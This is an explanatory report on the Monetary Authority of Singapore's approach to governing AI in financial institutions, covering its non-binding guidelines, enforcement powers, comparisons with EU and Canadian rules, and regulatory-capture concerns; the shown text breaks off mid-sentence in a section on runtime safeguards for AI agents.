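# Criticisms and assessments of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's approach to AI governance

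## What MAS asks of financial institutions that use AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and financial regulator. It licenses and supervises banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies, and calls all of them financial institutions, from global banks to fund managers with a handful of staff. Many use AI to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments, price insurance or answer customers. Since 2018 MAS has governed that use mainly through documents that carry no legal penalty: a set of principles, then software and handbooks produced with the industry, and most recently guidelines issued in October 2026, which start to apply in October 2027. Critics dispute whether MAS can enforce such guidance and whether more prescriptive regimes do better. They also ask whether a regulator that writes guidance with the firms it regulates ends up serving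 them, and how much a statistical measure of fairness can show.

MAS is responsible for developing Singapore's financial sector as well as supervising it. Its founding statute, the Monetary Authority of Singapore Act, lists among its objects fostering a sound and reputable financial centre and growing Singapore as an internationally competitive one. In 2026 MAS did both jobs in AI. In June it announced the Future of Finance Institute, which exists to speed up the adoption of new financial technology and is starting with AI, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026). On 18 November, six weeks after MAS issued its guidelines on AI risk, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, who is also Deputy Prime Minister and a trade minister, set out initiatives to support Singapore's "National AI Missions" for financial services (MAS, 2026). The two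 jobs need not conflict, since a financial centre with a reputation for careless AI would struggle to attract business, but MAS decides both how fast to promote AI and how strictly to supervise it.

### From principles to a toolkit

MAS began in 2018 with the FEAT principles, 14 short statements on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics. It drew them up with a committee that included people from the industry. Under the fairness principles, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group unless it can justify the decision, and it should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. Under the ethics principles, AI decisions should meet at least the same standards as human decisions. The accountability principles make a firm responsible for the models it buys as well as those it builds, and say it should give customers a way to appeal.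 Under the transparency principles, a firm should tell customers that it uses AI and, if they ask, explain which data affected the decision about them.

None of the 14 principles includes a threshold or a test. To check whether its credit model met the first principle, a bank had to decide for itself what "systematically" meant and what counted as a justification.

MAS set up Veritas in November 2019 to fill that gap (Sanganeria, 2026, *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*). Veritas is a consortium of financial and technology firms, convened by MAS to turn the principles into something a firm's data scientists could run. It worked through cases such as credit scoring and customer marketing, and published optional assessment methods with open-source software, first for fairness and later for the other three headings.

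Project MindForge followed in mid-2023, when banks had begun to try out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). MAS again led the project, working with banks and technology companies. The first phase produced a framework that groups the risks of generative AI under seven headings, from bias to cyber security.

In 2024 MAS looked at what banks were doing with AI through a thematic review, in which a supervisor examines one subject at several firms at once. It published its findings on 5 December 2024, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*. The good practices it described included independent validation or peer review of an AI system before deployment, with the depth of the review depending on the risk, and monitoring afterwards to check that the system still behaves as intended. Rahmat Lim's law firm summary, *MAS publishes information paper on AI model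 risk management*, adds that MAS encouraged all financial institutions, not only banks, to refer to these practices and was considering supervisory guidance for all of them.

The review also shifted the focus somewhat. The FEAT principles are mostly about the customers affected by a decision, while the 2024 paper is about model risk management, which is how banks guard against models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Bias can come up in both, but a risk manager first considers what a faulty model could do to the bank.

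MAS proposed its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists the draft's four areas: oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over the life cycle of an AI system, and the capability and capacity that a firm needs. MAS meant the guidelines to complement the FEAT principles, which would remain in place, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

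On 20 March 2026, MAS released the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which a consortium of 24 firms developed in the second phase of MindForge. It consists of a handbook on how to put AI risk management into practice and a set of case studies from the participating firms. The handbook's four sections follow those of the proposed Guidelines, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that MAS was still reviewing the consultation feedback at the time. Firms therefore had detailed advice on how to meet a standard that MAS could still change.

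Further joint work now runs under the BuildFin.ai programme. In its March release, MAS described the programme as the foundation for the next phase of collaboration on AI risk (Mondo Visione). In July 2026 the programme turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as making a payment. Lim (2026) reported a framework of safeguards for these agents in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*.

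### The 2026 Guidelines

MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists generative AI and AI agents as within their scope. Sections 3 to 6 contain the substantive guidance.

Section 3, on oversight, makes the board and senior management responsible for AI risk, with clear lines of accountability. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they have to set the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much AI risk it is willing to accept, and put in place frameworks, policies and procedures to keep it within that limit.

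Section 4 covers how a firm finds out what AI it has and how much each use matters. Under the 2025 draft, a firm would first identify where it uses AI, then keep an inventory of those uses and assess the risk of each. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists the three dimensions of this assessment as impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm that a failure could do to the firm or its customers. Complexity relates to how hard the system is to understand and check, and reliance to how far the firm depends on its output without a person stepping in. A model that turns down loan applications with no human review would score high on impact and reliance, while a tool that tidies up the minutes of internal meetings would score low on both, however complex its model.

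Section 5 covers controls over an AI system's life cycle, from data selection to retirement. In the draft, these included data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management, and the assessment under Section 4 would determine how heavily a firm applied them. Section 6, on capability and capacity, covers whether the firm has people who understand the AI it uses and technology fit to run it.

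MAS summed up the final text in four "key expectations", which do not match the four sections one for one. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists them as overseeing AI with clear accountabilities, managing AI risks across the life cycle, managing the risks from third-party AI, and applying the guidelines in proportion to risk. MAS presumably singled out third-party AI and proportionality because they matter in every section.

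CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that a financial institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even when another company developed, operates or provides it. A small insurer that rents a chatbot from a large technology company therefore answers to MAS for what the chatbot tells policyholders, even though the insurer may have little power to inspect the model or stop the supplier from changing it. The FEAT principles already made firms accountable for models sourced from outside, and the Guidelines make this accountability part of MAS's supervisory assessment of a firm.

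Under the principle of proportionality, MAS lets each firm decide how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use, so two firms can run quite different controls and both satisfy MAS. The firm's own risk assessment therefore matters a great deal, because a firm that underrates a system's risk under Section 4 will also apply lighter controls to it under Section 5.

Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and inventories, and until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capability. The draft had offered a single transition period of 12 months, which the final timetable keeps for the first pair of sections and doubles for the second. The order is practical, since a firm cannot fit controls to systems it has not yet listed, but it means that testing, monitoring and the other controls closest to the customer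 come last. As of December 2026, no firm has yet had to meet any part of the Guidelines, so all judgements of them, favourable or not, are based on the text and timetable.

The Guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for them, Tan reported.

### What follows from a breach

MAS sorts its instruments by legal force. Four of them matter here.

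An act, such as the Banking Act, is a law that Parliament passes. Regulations are subsidiary legislation that fills in the details of an act. They also have the force of law, and may make breaching them a criminal offence. A notice is a kind of direction that imposes legally binding requirements on a whole class of firms, such as all banks or all life insurers, and MAS can specify that breaching it is an offence.

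MAS guidelines set out principles or best practice. Breaching one is not a criminal offence and attracts no civil penalty. MAS encourages firms to observe the spirit of its guidelines, and how well a firm does so may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm. Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* also describes the guidelines as not legally binding, but notes that a firm's observance of them can affect the assessment.

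The 2026 Guidelines are guidelines in this technical sense. MAS calls their contents "supervisory expectations", which fits this status, since MAS judges firms against them but falling short is not in itself an offence. Guidelines also fall outside what MAS itself calls regulation. *Tenets of Effective Regulation*, MAS's monograph on how it makes rules, uses the word to mean in particular the creation of legally enforceable rules through legislation, regulations, directions and notices, and does not list guidelines among them.

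Section 3 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022* (Singapore Government Gazette, 2022) empowers MAS to issue directions to financial institutions, so MAS appears to have chosen not to issue a notice on AI. Binding rules on other subjects, such as technology risk, still apply to a firm's use of AI.

### Two distinctions

Much of the argument about MAS's approach conflates two questions. The first is whether a firm has to comply, that is, whether the rules are binding or voluntary. The second is how much the rules leave the firm to decide. Under principles-based rules, the regulator states the outcome and the firm chooses the means, while under prescriptive rules the regulator states the steps.

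A MAS document can be binding or non-binding, and either kind can be principles-based or prescriptive. A notice ordering banks to "treat loan applicants fairly when using AI" would be binding and principles-based, while one ordering them to revalidate every credit model each January would be binding and prescriptive. A handbook recommending the same yearly revalidation would also be prescriptive, but a bank could ignore it.

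Some commentary on the Guidelines confuses how detailed they are with how binding they are. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* calls the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, which concerns detail, but its reference to "detailed controls which FIs must adopt" overstates the draft's force. Digital Policy Alert uses the language of legislation, writing of "requirements" that "enter into force" in 2027 and 2028. This shorthand does little harm in a compliance department, since a bank that ignores its supervisor's expectations takes a serious risk. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* makes the distinction, describing the draft and the March handbook as concrete but non-binding.

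Each of MAS's AI instruments has a place on both scales.

| Instrument | Voluntary or binding | Principles-based or prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles (2018) | Voluntary | Principles-based, in very general terms |
| Veritas methods and software (from 2019) | Voluntary | Detailed steps, which a firm may replace with its own |
| MindForge generative AI framework (2023) | Voluntary | Principles-based: a map of risks to consider |
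| Thematic review paper (December 2024) | Voluntary, though MAS encourages its use | In between: examples of what some banks do |
| Consultation draft (November 2025) | No force, as a proposal | Principles-based, with named controls |
| AI Risk Management Toolkit (March 2026) | Voluntary | Detailed practical advice and worked cases |
| 2026 Guidelines (October 2026) | Not legally binding, but MAS judges firms by them | Principles-based, with expectations for each area of control |

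The 2026 Guidelines are hard to place on the first scale, from voluntary to binding. They are not legally binding, but "voluntary" is too weak a word because they affect how supervisors assess a firm. They are a real step up from the FEAT principles because MAS has now told every firm what it expects and by when. However, the most specific documents, the Veritas methods and the MindForge handbook, are optional, while the Guidelines, which carry the most weight, let each firm choose how to meet them. A supervisor who finds a bank's testing inadequate will therefore have to argue from a broad expectation, and the bank can reply that it met that expectation equally well in a different way.

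## Whether non-binding guidance can be enforced, and how it compares with binding rules

The argument that MAS cannot enforce its AI guidance has three steps:

- Firms follow guidance that carries no penalty only where it suits them.
- Outsiders cannot see which firms follow it, so neither customers nor the press can put pressure on those that do not.
- Customers therefore have no protection where good practice would cost the firm money.

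Suppose a bank's credit model rejects too many reliable self-employed borrowers. To fix it, the bank would have to gather new data and test the model again, but losing these customers costs it little. Rejected applicants see only their own refusals, so they cannot tell whether there is a pattern. Under the FEAT principles, the bank should justify the disadvantage to these borrowers, but the principles themselves impose no penalty if it never checks whether that disadvantage exists.

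Banks need their supervisor's goodwill for much of what they do, so the claim about self-interest describes them poorly when it assumes that a firm cares only about the formal penalty attached to a particular document. The claim about visibility is largely right. Whether customers go unprotected therefore depends on whether MAS, which can examine firms' internal practices, does so and acts on what it finds.

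Nydia Remolina, a law professor at Singapore Management University, makes a more sympathetic version of the criticism in *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions* (2025). The paper examines algorithmic auditing, meaning structured checks on an AI system and on how a firm controls it. Remolina praises Singapore's tools for turning principles into measurable checks for specific uses, but sees it as a key limitation that they are voluntary. A bank that expects to do badly on a fairness assessment can choose not to run one, so good results from firms that volunteer are weak evidence of how other firms would do.

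Remolina also wants audits to cover organisational and human factors, because how staff interpret and use an AI system's output matters as much as the output itself. For example, a credit model might pass every statistical test while loan officers accept its refusals without reading the file. Making the existing software compulsory would not detect this problem.

Her paper covers MAS's own tools, Veritas and MindForge, as well as AI Verify and Project Moonshot, which are testing tools from Singapore's wider AI policy and serve firms in any industry. The difference matters for enforcement because MAS has powers over banks that no authority has over most other companies that use AI.

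### What MAS can do without an AI offence

MAS can demand information from the firms it licenses, inspect them, and act when it finds their risk management weak. It does not need a specific offence of misusing AI to do this. An untested credit model is a weakness in risk management even without a guideline on AI, although a guideline makes it easier for an inspector to object.

MAS's treatment of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, shows these powers in use, though the case was about service outages, not AI. DBS's digital banking became widely unavailable on 29 March 2023. In April, MAS directed the bank to hire an independent third party to review the people, processes and technology behind its digital services, as Investment International (2023) reported. DBS's digital banking and cash machines failed again on 5 May.

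In May MAS required DBS to hold more capital against operational risk, the risk of losses from failed systems and processes. It raised the multiplier on DBS's risk-weighted assets for operational risk to 1.8, from the 1.5 it had set in 2022 after an outage the year before. For a bank with S$10 billion of such assets and a capital requirement of 10%, a multiplier of 1.8 would increase the capital needed from S$1 billion to S$1.8 billion. Connected to India's *Singapore banking* put DBS's total extra capital, including the 2022 requirement, at about S$1.6 billion.

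Unlike a fine, the measure let DBS keep the money, but the bank could not use it to support new lending or pay it out to shareholders. Such a measure can last as long as the problem does, which gives the bank a reason to fix the cause.

On 1 November 2023 MAS went further and stopped DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months. During that time the bank could not acquire new business ventures or shrink its branch and cash machine networks. MAS expected the structural repairs to take up to 24 months and warned that disruptions might still occur in the meantime, according to Malay Mail (2023).

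MAS let the pause end on 30 April 2024. It said DBS had made "substantive progress" on its shortcomings, including technology risk governance and incident management, but kept the 1.8 multiplier until the bank could show that its services were reliable. *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* (Ang, 2024) quotes the bank's chief executive, Piyush Gupta, as saying that the pause had allowed it to reflect on what it needed to improve. DBS (2024) promised that lifting the restrictions would not weaken its focus on resilience. A bank under supervision would be expected to say this, so MAS's finding of progress is better evidence that the measures worked.

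The DBS case applies only partly to AI. DBS's customers knew at once that they could not log in, but a model that wrongly refuses loans causes no outage, so MAS would have to discover the fault through an inspection or a run of complaints. MAS also had a binding notice on technology risk, which limited unscheduled downtime in a bank's critical systems to four hours in any twelve months, but it has set no such numerical limit for AI.

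As of December 2026, no public MAS action appears to have cited either the FEAT principles or the 2026 Guidelines. No part of the Guidelines applies yet, so the lack of cases is not evidence of how they will be enforced. Eight years without a public case on the FEAT principles is harder to interpret. Banks may have complied, MAS may have dealt with problems in private (as bank supervisors usually do), or MAS may not have checked very thoroughly, and the public record does not show which.

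### What MAS found at the banks

The best public evidence of what banks do comes from MAS's mid-2024 thematic review. Its paper on the findings, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), describes significant use of AI in risk management, customer service and internal operations. Many of the models were conventional, such as systems built from decision trees to detect suspicious transactions or estimate how many borrowers would repay early. Generative AI was at an early stage, and banks were using it to help staff rather than to deal directly with customers.

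Most of the banks had written central statements on using AI fairly, ethically, accountably and transparently, the four FEAT headings. Some had also linked those statements to key controls, and the controls to the functions responsible for them. That fewer banks had taken this second step slightly supports the critics, because stating principles takes less effort than operating controls, but a bank that had not mapped its controls this way might still have had them.

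Banks appeared to do better at record-keeping. Most kept a formal inventory of where they used AI, which also helped them keep each system within its approved purpose, so that a model approved for ranking marketing leads would not be used to decide who gets a loan. However, MAS found considerable ambiguity about what counts as AI. Most banks had extended their existing definition of a model, and the staff who controlled model risk often made the final decision.

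These findings show that banks had built real controls before MAS issued any AI guidelines, which counts against the claim that firms ignore guidance that carries no penalty. But the FEAT principles may not have been the cause, since banks manage model risk partly because bad models lose them money. Banks have less financial reason to prevent errors like the wrongful refusals of self-employed applicants in the earlier example, which cost them little.

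MAS chose the banks it reviewed, and its stated aim was to gather good practices to share, not to measure failures. It reported what "most" or "some" banks did, without naming them, and acknowledged that the maturity of AI risk management might vary significantly between institutions. Customers cannot use the paper to find out how their own bank manages AI risk, and it is even less informative for customers of insurers or small fund managers.

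The Guidelines should make later reviews more thorough. Hogan Lovells called the draft and the handbook "supervisory-ready" and thought they made MAS more likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections and thematic reviews. The reasoning is sound, though the firm sells advice on meeting such expectations and so has some interest in their being taken seriously. Under the draft, a bank would document how it developed a model in enough detail for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially reproduce the results. An inspector could ask for that documentation and, if the bank had none, find fault without first deciding what makes a model fair.

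### One loan applicant under two regimes

The European Union chose a binding law instead, the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI in all industries. Apart from the uses it bans, the Act places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, but not detecting fraud. If a bank used the same model to score applicants for personal loans in Singapore and the EU, its use in the EU would therefore be classed as high-risk.

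| | 2026 Guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | The bank rates the model's impact, complexity and reliance | The law classes the model as high-risk |
| Main duties | Inventory, then controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring, scaled to the bank's rating | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security |
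| Checks before use | The bank's own testing and review | The bank's own conformity assessment, registration in an EU database and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights |
| Applicant's rights | None; the FEAT principles recommend an explanation on request and a way to appeal | Notice that the bank is using high-risk AI, an explanation of the decision and a complaint to a regulator |
| Penalties | None for the breach itself, but MAS can take supervisory measures | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
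| Start | 7 October 2027 for oversight and inventory, 7 October 2028 for life cycle controls and capability | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Before launch, the Singapore and EU regimes are more alike than their difference in legal force suggests, because in both the bank largely checks its own model. The bank carries out the EU's conformity assessment for credit scoring itself, with no outside inspector, although it must then sign a declaration that the model complies and is legally responsible for that declaration. As in Singapore, the bank's financial supervisor will normally oversee it after that, in the EU's case by enforcing the AI Act.

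The regimes differ once the bank turns the applicant down. In the EU, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives her further rights against fully automated decisions, including the right to have a person review the case. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the outcome.

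In Singapore, the same applicant depends on whether the bank has adopted the FEAT recommendations on explanations and appeals. She can complain to the bank or to MAS, but the Guidelines do not entitle her to an explanation. Singapore's data protection law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right either.

Redress under European law is also limited. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, and complaining to a regulator does not get a rejected applicant the loan. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. An applicant may claim damages under the GDPR if she can prove both a breach and her loss.

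The penalties are hard to compare directly. For a bank with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's 3% ceiling is €600 million, though a regulator may never impose the maximum. The S$1.6 billion in the DBS case was larger, but it was capital that the bank kept. The more useful difference is that a bank can read the EU's ceiling in advance but has to guess how MAS would respond to a bad credit model.

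MAS's Guidelines cover more financial uses of AI than the AI Act's high-risk rules, which apply chiefly to credit scoring and to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Models that flag suspicious payments or trade bonds mostly fall outside those rules, but the Guidelines cover both. For much of what a bank does with AI, MAS therefore expects more than the Act requires.

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but its timetable has still slipped. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months while the technical standards meant to support them were running late. The duties now start eight weeks after MAS's first deadline and ten months before its second. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems put into service before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches its scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly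 change the design could stay outside the new duties for years, while MAS will already expect the bank to list that model in its inventory. As of December 2026, neither set of new rules yet helps a rejected applicant, though an applicant in the EU can rely on the GDPR.

### Canada's detailed guideline

A regulator can issue detailed guidance without giving it legal force, as Canada's has done. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, issued the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older kinds of model.

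Under E-23, the bank would list the loan model in an inventory with a risk rating, have people independent of its developers review it, and monitor it until it was retired. The guideline also sets out what information an inventory entry should contain. But E-23 is a supervisory guideline like MAS's, not a statute, and it gives the rejected applicant no right to an explanation.

MAS could therefore make its Guidelines much more specific without going to Parliament. That would help a bank's risk managers and inspectors, but it would do little for the applicant, who needs a right she can enforce herself.

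### Flexibility, certainty and redress

Some criticism of "Singapore's approach" concerns the country's AI policy as a whole rather than MAS. JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that Singapore has no law that directly regulates AI, and Mondaq (2026) says the country still relies on existing laws, voluntary frameworks and sector-specific guidance. An online retailer that ignores a voluntary AI framework does not risk losing a licence, and no supervisor reads its model files. Remolina's objection to voluntary tools is therefore stronger for such businesses than for banks, because MAS can treat a bank's poor control of AI as poor risk management.

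The case for flexible guidance is strongest when it covers how banks should control their models. A test that MAS fixed in law in 2018 would have suited the credit models of the time, before banks used generative AI. MAS can revise a guideline without legislation, and may do so for AI agents after its 2027 consultation. The EU, by contrast, had to amend a statute to change a date. Flexible guidance can also allow for differences between firms, since a fund manager with six staff and one purchased chatbot needs different controls from a large bank such as DBS.

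That flexibility leaves firms with some uncertainty. A bank can show that it complied with a precise rule, but it learns whether its testing met a broad expectation when an inspector gives an opinion. Binding law does not remove this problem. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a bank must work out what that means for a credit model much as it would under MAS's Guidelines. Detailed standards may eventually make the EU's requirements clearer, and MAS's optional handbook can partly do the same for its Guidelines in Singapore.

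Flexibility is a weak argument against binding rules on individual redress. Letting banks choose their testing methods does not justify letting them choose whether to explain a loan refusal. MAS could keep the controls in guidelines and issue a binding notice requiring banks to disclose the use of AI in lending, give reasons on request and have a person review disputed decisions. The FEAT principles already recommend most of this, so banks that follow them would have little to change.

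Even if MAS issued a notice, it would have to publish more of its inspection findings to make firms' conduct visible. It could report, for example, how many firms fell short on testing or fairness and how many had fixed the problems a year later, without naming anyone.

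## Writing the guidance with industry, and the risk of regulatory capture

MAS has written much of its AI guidance with the firms that have to follow it. This exposes it to the charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. The groups MAS hears from partly determine how far it would go in giving customers rights or publishing its inspectors' findings.

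Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who spend their weeks with bankers may find it easier to picture a rule's burden on banks than its benefit to customers, whom they seldom meet. They also rely on the banks to explain how their AI systems work.

A regulator can consult industry without being captured by it. Consulting firms shows a regulator which proposals would fail in practice, and working with a bank's engineers gives it expertise it might struggle to hire. It may also agree with a firm because the firm is right. Suppose MAS proposed that banks test every new chatbot for a month, and the banks replied that a week would find the same faults. If the evidence supported the banks, MAS could cut the test to a week without harming customers, but cutting it without evidence would save the banks three weeks' work and might expose customers to undetected faults.

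Outsiders can check who wrote a document and whether anyone involved represented customers, though they cannot see officials' motives. They can also compare the draft with the final text to see whether the regulator moved towards industry's requests without giving a public reason. Such a move is more worrying when it leaves customers worse off. This comparison can miss earlier influence, because firms that shaped the draft may have little left to ask for.

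The charge against MAS is that the way it produces its guidance creates a structural risk of capture. It does not imply that any official acted improperly.

### Who sat at the table

MAS described the Veritas consortium as 27 "industry players" when it announced five white papers on the FEAT principles in 2022. Four teams within the consortium did the core work, according to Mondo Visione's copy of the announcement.

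| Product | Firms that developed it | Where they applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness method (refined version) | Swiss Re, Accenture | Insurance underwriting |
| Ethics and accountability method | United Overseas Bank (UOB), AXA, Accenture | Customer marketing, insurance fraud detection |
| Transparency method | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Credit scoring, customer marketing |
| Software toolkit, version one | Accenture and Bank of China, with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB | Automated fairness measurements |

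These nine firms are five banks, two insurers and two suppliers. The suppliers are Accenture, a consultancy that worked on three of the four products, and Truera, which sold software for testing and explaining AI models. The firms' interests differ somewhat, since a supplier may profit from an elaborate method when a bank would prefer a cheaper one, but none of them was there to represent rejected borrowers.

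MAS described the 24 members of the MindForge consortium as banks, insurers, capital markets firms and "other industry partners", according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). These descriptions suggest that neither consortium included a consumer or civil society body, though they do not list every member.

A consumer group would have had little to add to some of the work, such as connecting the fairness software to a bank's IT systems. It could have added more to the transparency method, which helps a firm decide how much to explain about a model's predictions, and to whom. Two banks and a software supplier developed the method and applied it to credit scoring. A borrower who had been refused a loan might well have wanted a fuller explanation than a lender would think necessary.

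MAS has a good case for writing its guidance with industry. Banks and insurers have the models and the data, so they can test whether a method works on real credit or underwriting decisions. Officials working alone might write a method that reads well but can't be run. Firms outside the consortium also benefit, since a small lender can use the open-source software without paying for its development.

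Sopnendu Mohanty, then MAS's chief fintech officer, said the Veritas tools would improve firms' technical ability to develop responsible AI. He also presented the partnership as a way to build trust in AI adoption and foster innovation, which are goals of both MAS's development work and its supervision. In March 2026, his successor, Kenneth Gay, spoke of "continuous engagement" with the industry.

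MAS formally controls the supervisory standard. It issued the Guidelines under its own name after a public consultation, and it plans to update the industry's MindForge handbook to reflect its expectations. But Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS based the draft Guidelines on its review of major banks and on discussions with financial institutions. Firms therefore had a chance to influence the text before the public saw it.

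### What the trade bodies wanted

Two trade bodies wrote to MAS on 30 January 2026, the day before the consultation closed. One was the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), which has about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. Its letter (ASIFMA, 2026) supported MAS's overall approach but asked for many changes, four of which would have affected firms' workloads.

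MAS had proposed that any firm whose overall AI risk was material set up a dedicated committee, drawn from across the firm, to oversee that risk. ASIFMA's members replied that most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees that could do this, and that a new one should not be mandatory. The request seems reasonable, since an existing committee with the right people could oversee AI as well as a new one. But a committee with a full agenda might spend little time on AI.

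ASIFMA wanted the inventory of AI uses to have full entries only for higher-risk uses and minimal details for the rest, arguing that recording everything would discourage firms from adopting AI. It also asked whether several AI agents running on one system would each need an entry. Shorter entries would save effort on minor tools, but if a bank wrongly rated a credit tool as low-risk, an inspector would be less likely to spot the mistake from a short entry.

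ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that a firm could rely on its parent's committees and risk frameworks, keep its inventory at global or regional level, and appoint a senior risk officer based outside Singapore. MAS had already granted part of this in its November draft, which, as Sanganeria noted, let branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms use their parents' AI risk frameworks. A bank that builds its models in London would gain little from copying its whole governance structure in Singapore, but MAS might find it harder to get answers from an officer in another country.

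Most of the firms ASIFMA spoke for also wanted the expectations on suppliers to cover only AI that a financial institution buys, not AI that suppliers use in their own work. For example, the expectations would not cover AI that a contractor uses to sort the claims it processes for an insurer. ASIFMA argued that a firm cannot run detailed checks on a system it neither configures nor manages, and that suppliers should answer for what they control. This difficulty is real, but a policyholder whose claim the contractor wrongly rejects has a contract with the insurer and may never have heard of the contractor.

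Counting concessions would be a poor way to measure capture, because the other requests in the letter would affect customers in different ways. ASIFMA asked MAS to remove references to particular types of computer processor, which would hardly affect customers. It also asked for clearer guidance on which personal attributes count as protected, what firms should tell customers about AI and how customers should be able to seek redress, all of which could help customers. But it also proposed letting firms move AI from a small pilot into deployment before they had finished evaluating and testing it, which would put much of the risk on customers.

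ASIFMA also found the draft too focused on risks. It recommended that MAS highlight the benefits of AI and restate its aim of driving adoption across the sector. A trade body can more easily ask this of MAS than of a regulator that only supervises.

The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers around the world, objected to having detailed guidelines specific to AI. It argued that rules on accurate information, cybersecurity and operational resilience already bind fund managers whatever technology they use, and that special rules for AI could discourage them from adopting useful tools. It wanted MAS to concentrate on collaborative work such as MindForge, and to wait for the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of securities regulators, to decide whether it needed to do more on AI. If MAS went ahead anyway, the institute wanted global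 fund managers to be able to use their group's staff and policies.

### What MAS accepted and refused

*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) states that MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. The table compares the main requests with what MAS announced in October 2026.

| Request | Outcome |
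|---|---|
| No AI-specific guidelines | Refused: MAS issued them for all financial institutions |
| Narrower scope for suppliers' AI | Refused on accountability: a firm answers for AI in the services it delivers, even if a third party operates it |
| More time | Accepted: 12 months became 24 for life cycle controls and capability |
| Use of the parent's frameworks | Largely in the draft already |
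| No mandatory AI committee | Not clear from MAS's key expectations, which call for "clear accountabilities" |
| Shorter inventory entries for low-risk uses | Not clear from the key expectations, though proportionality points that way |

MAS's two refusals are evidence against regulatory capture. The institute wanted MAS to keep to voluntary material produced with industry, but MAS went on to set expectations by which it will judge every firm. MAS may have eased some of the detailed checks on suppliers, but according to CNA it did not let firms pass responsibility to those suppliers.

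The Guidelines will also cost firms money. In a note published by Conventus Law, lawyers at Linklaters expected firms in Singapore to need major work to comply with the draft. Costly rules can benefit large firms if small rivals find them harder to meet, so the expense does not rule out capture. But ASIFMA asked for simpler templates for smaller institutions, which does not look like an attempt to keep them out of the market.

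The extra year is the clearest move towards industry's position. ASIFMA's members had not objected to 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, though the association also suggested a longer or phased timetable. Phasing the work makes practical sense, but Xinhua's short report on the announcement gives no reason from MAS for doing so. A rejected borrower could fairly ask why a large bank that has kept an inventory since before 2024 needs until October 2028 to meet expectations on fairness.

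The changes in wording on the committee and the inventory are not enough to show regulatory capture. Critics would have grounds to allege it if MAS dropped the committee only because firms disliked it, but not if MAS was persuaded that existing committees work just as well.

When MAS published the draft, Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director, defended the approach as a whole, saying that proportionate, risk-based guidelines would enable responsible innovation by firms that put the relevant safeguards in place. That explains why MAS would not want heavy controls on a minor tool, but not why all firms should have the same extra year, whatever the risk of their systems.

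### AI agents

The question of who writes the guidance is more urgent for AI agents, because firms are already building them and detailed rules do not yet exist. ASIFMA complained that the draft Guidelines still seemed to rest on assumptions from older kinds of machine learning. It asked for more guidance on systems in which several agents work together, since an error by one agent can grow as others act on it.

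On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act. Fintech News Singapore reported that the paper covers agents that might make payments, submit trades, approve credit applications or settle insurance claims without a person approving each step.

SAFR places a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. Suppose a company's agent wants to pay a supplier S$40,000. Before any money moves, the software:

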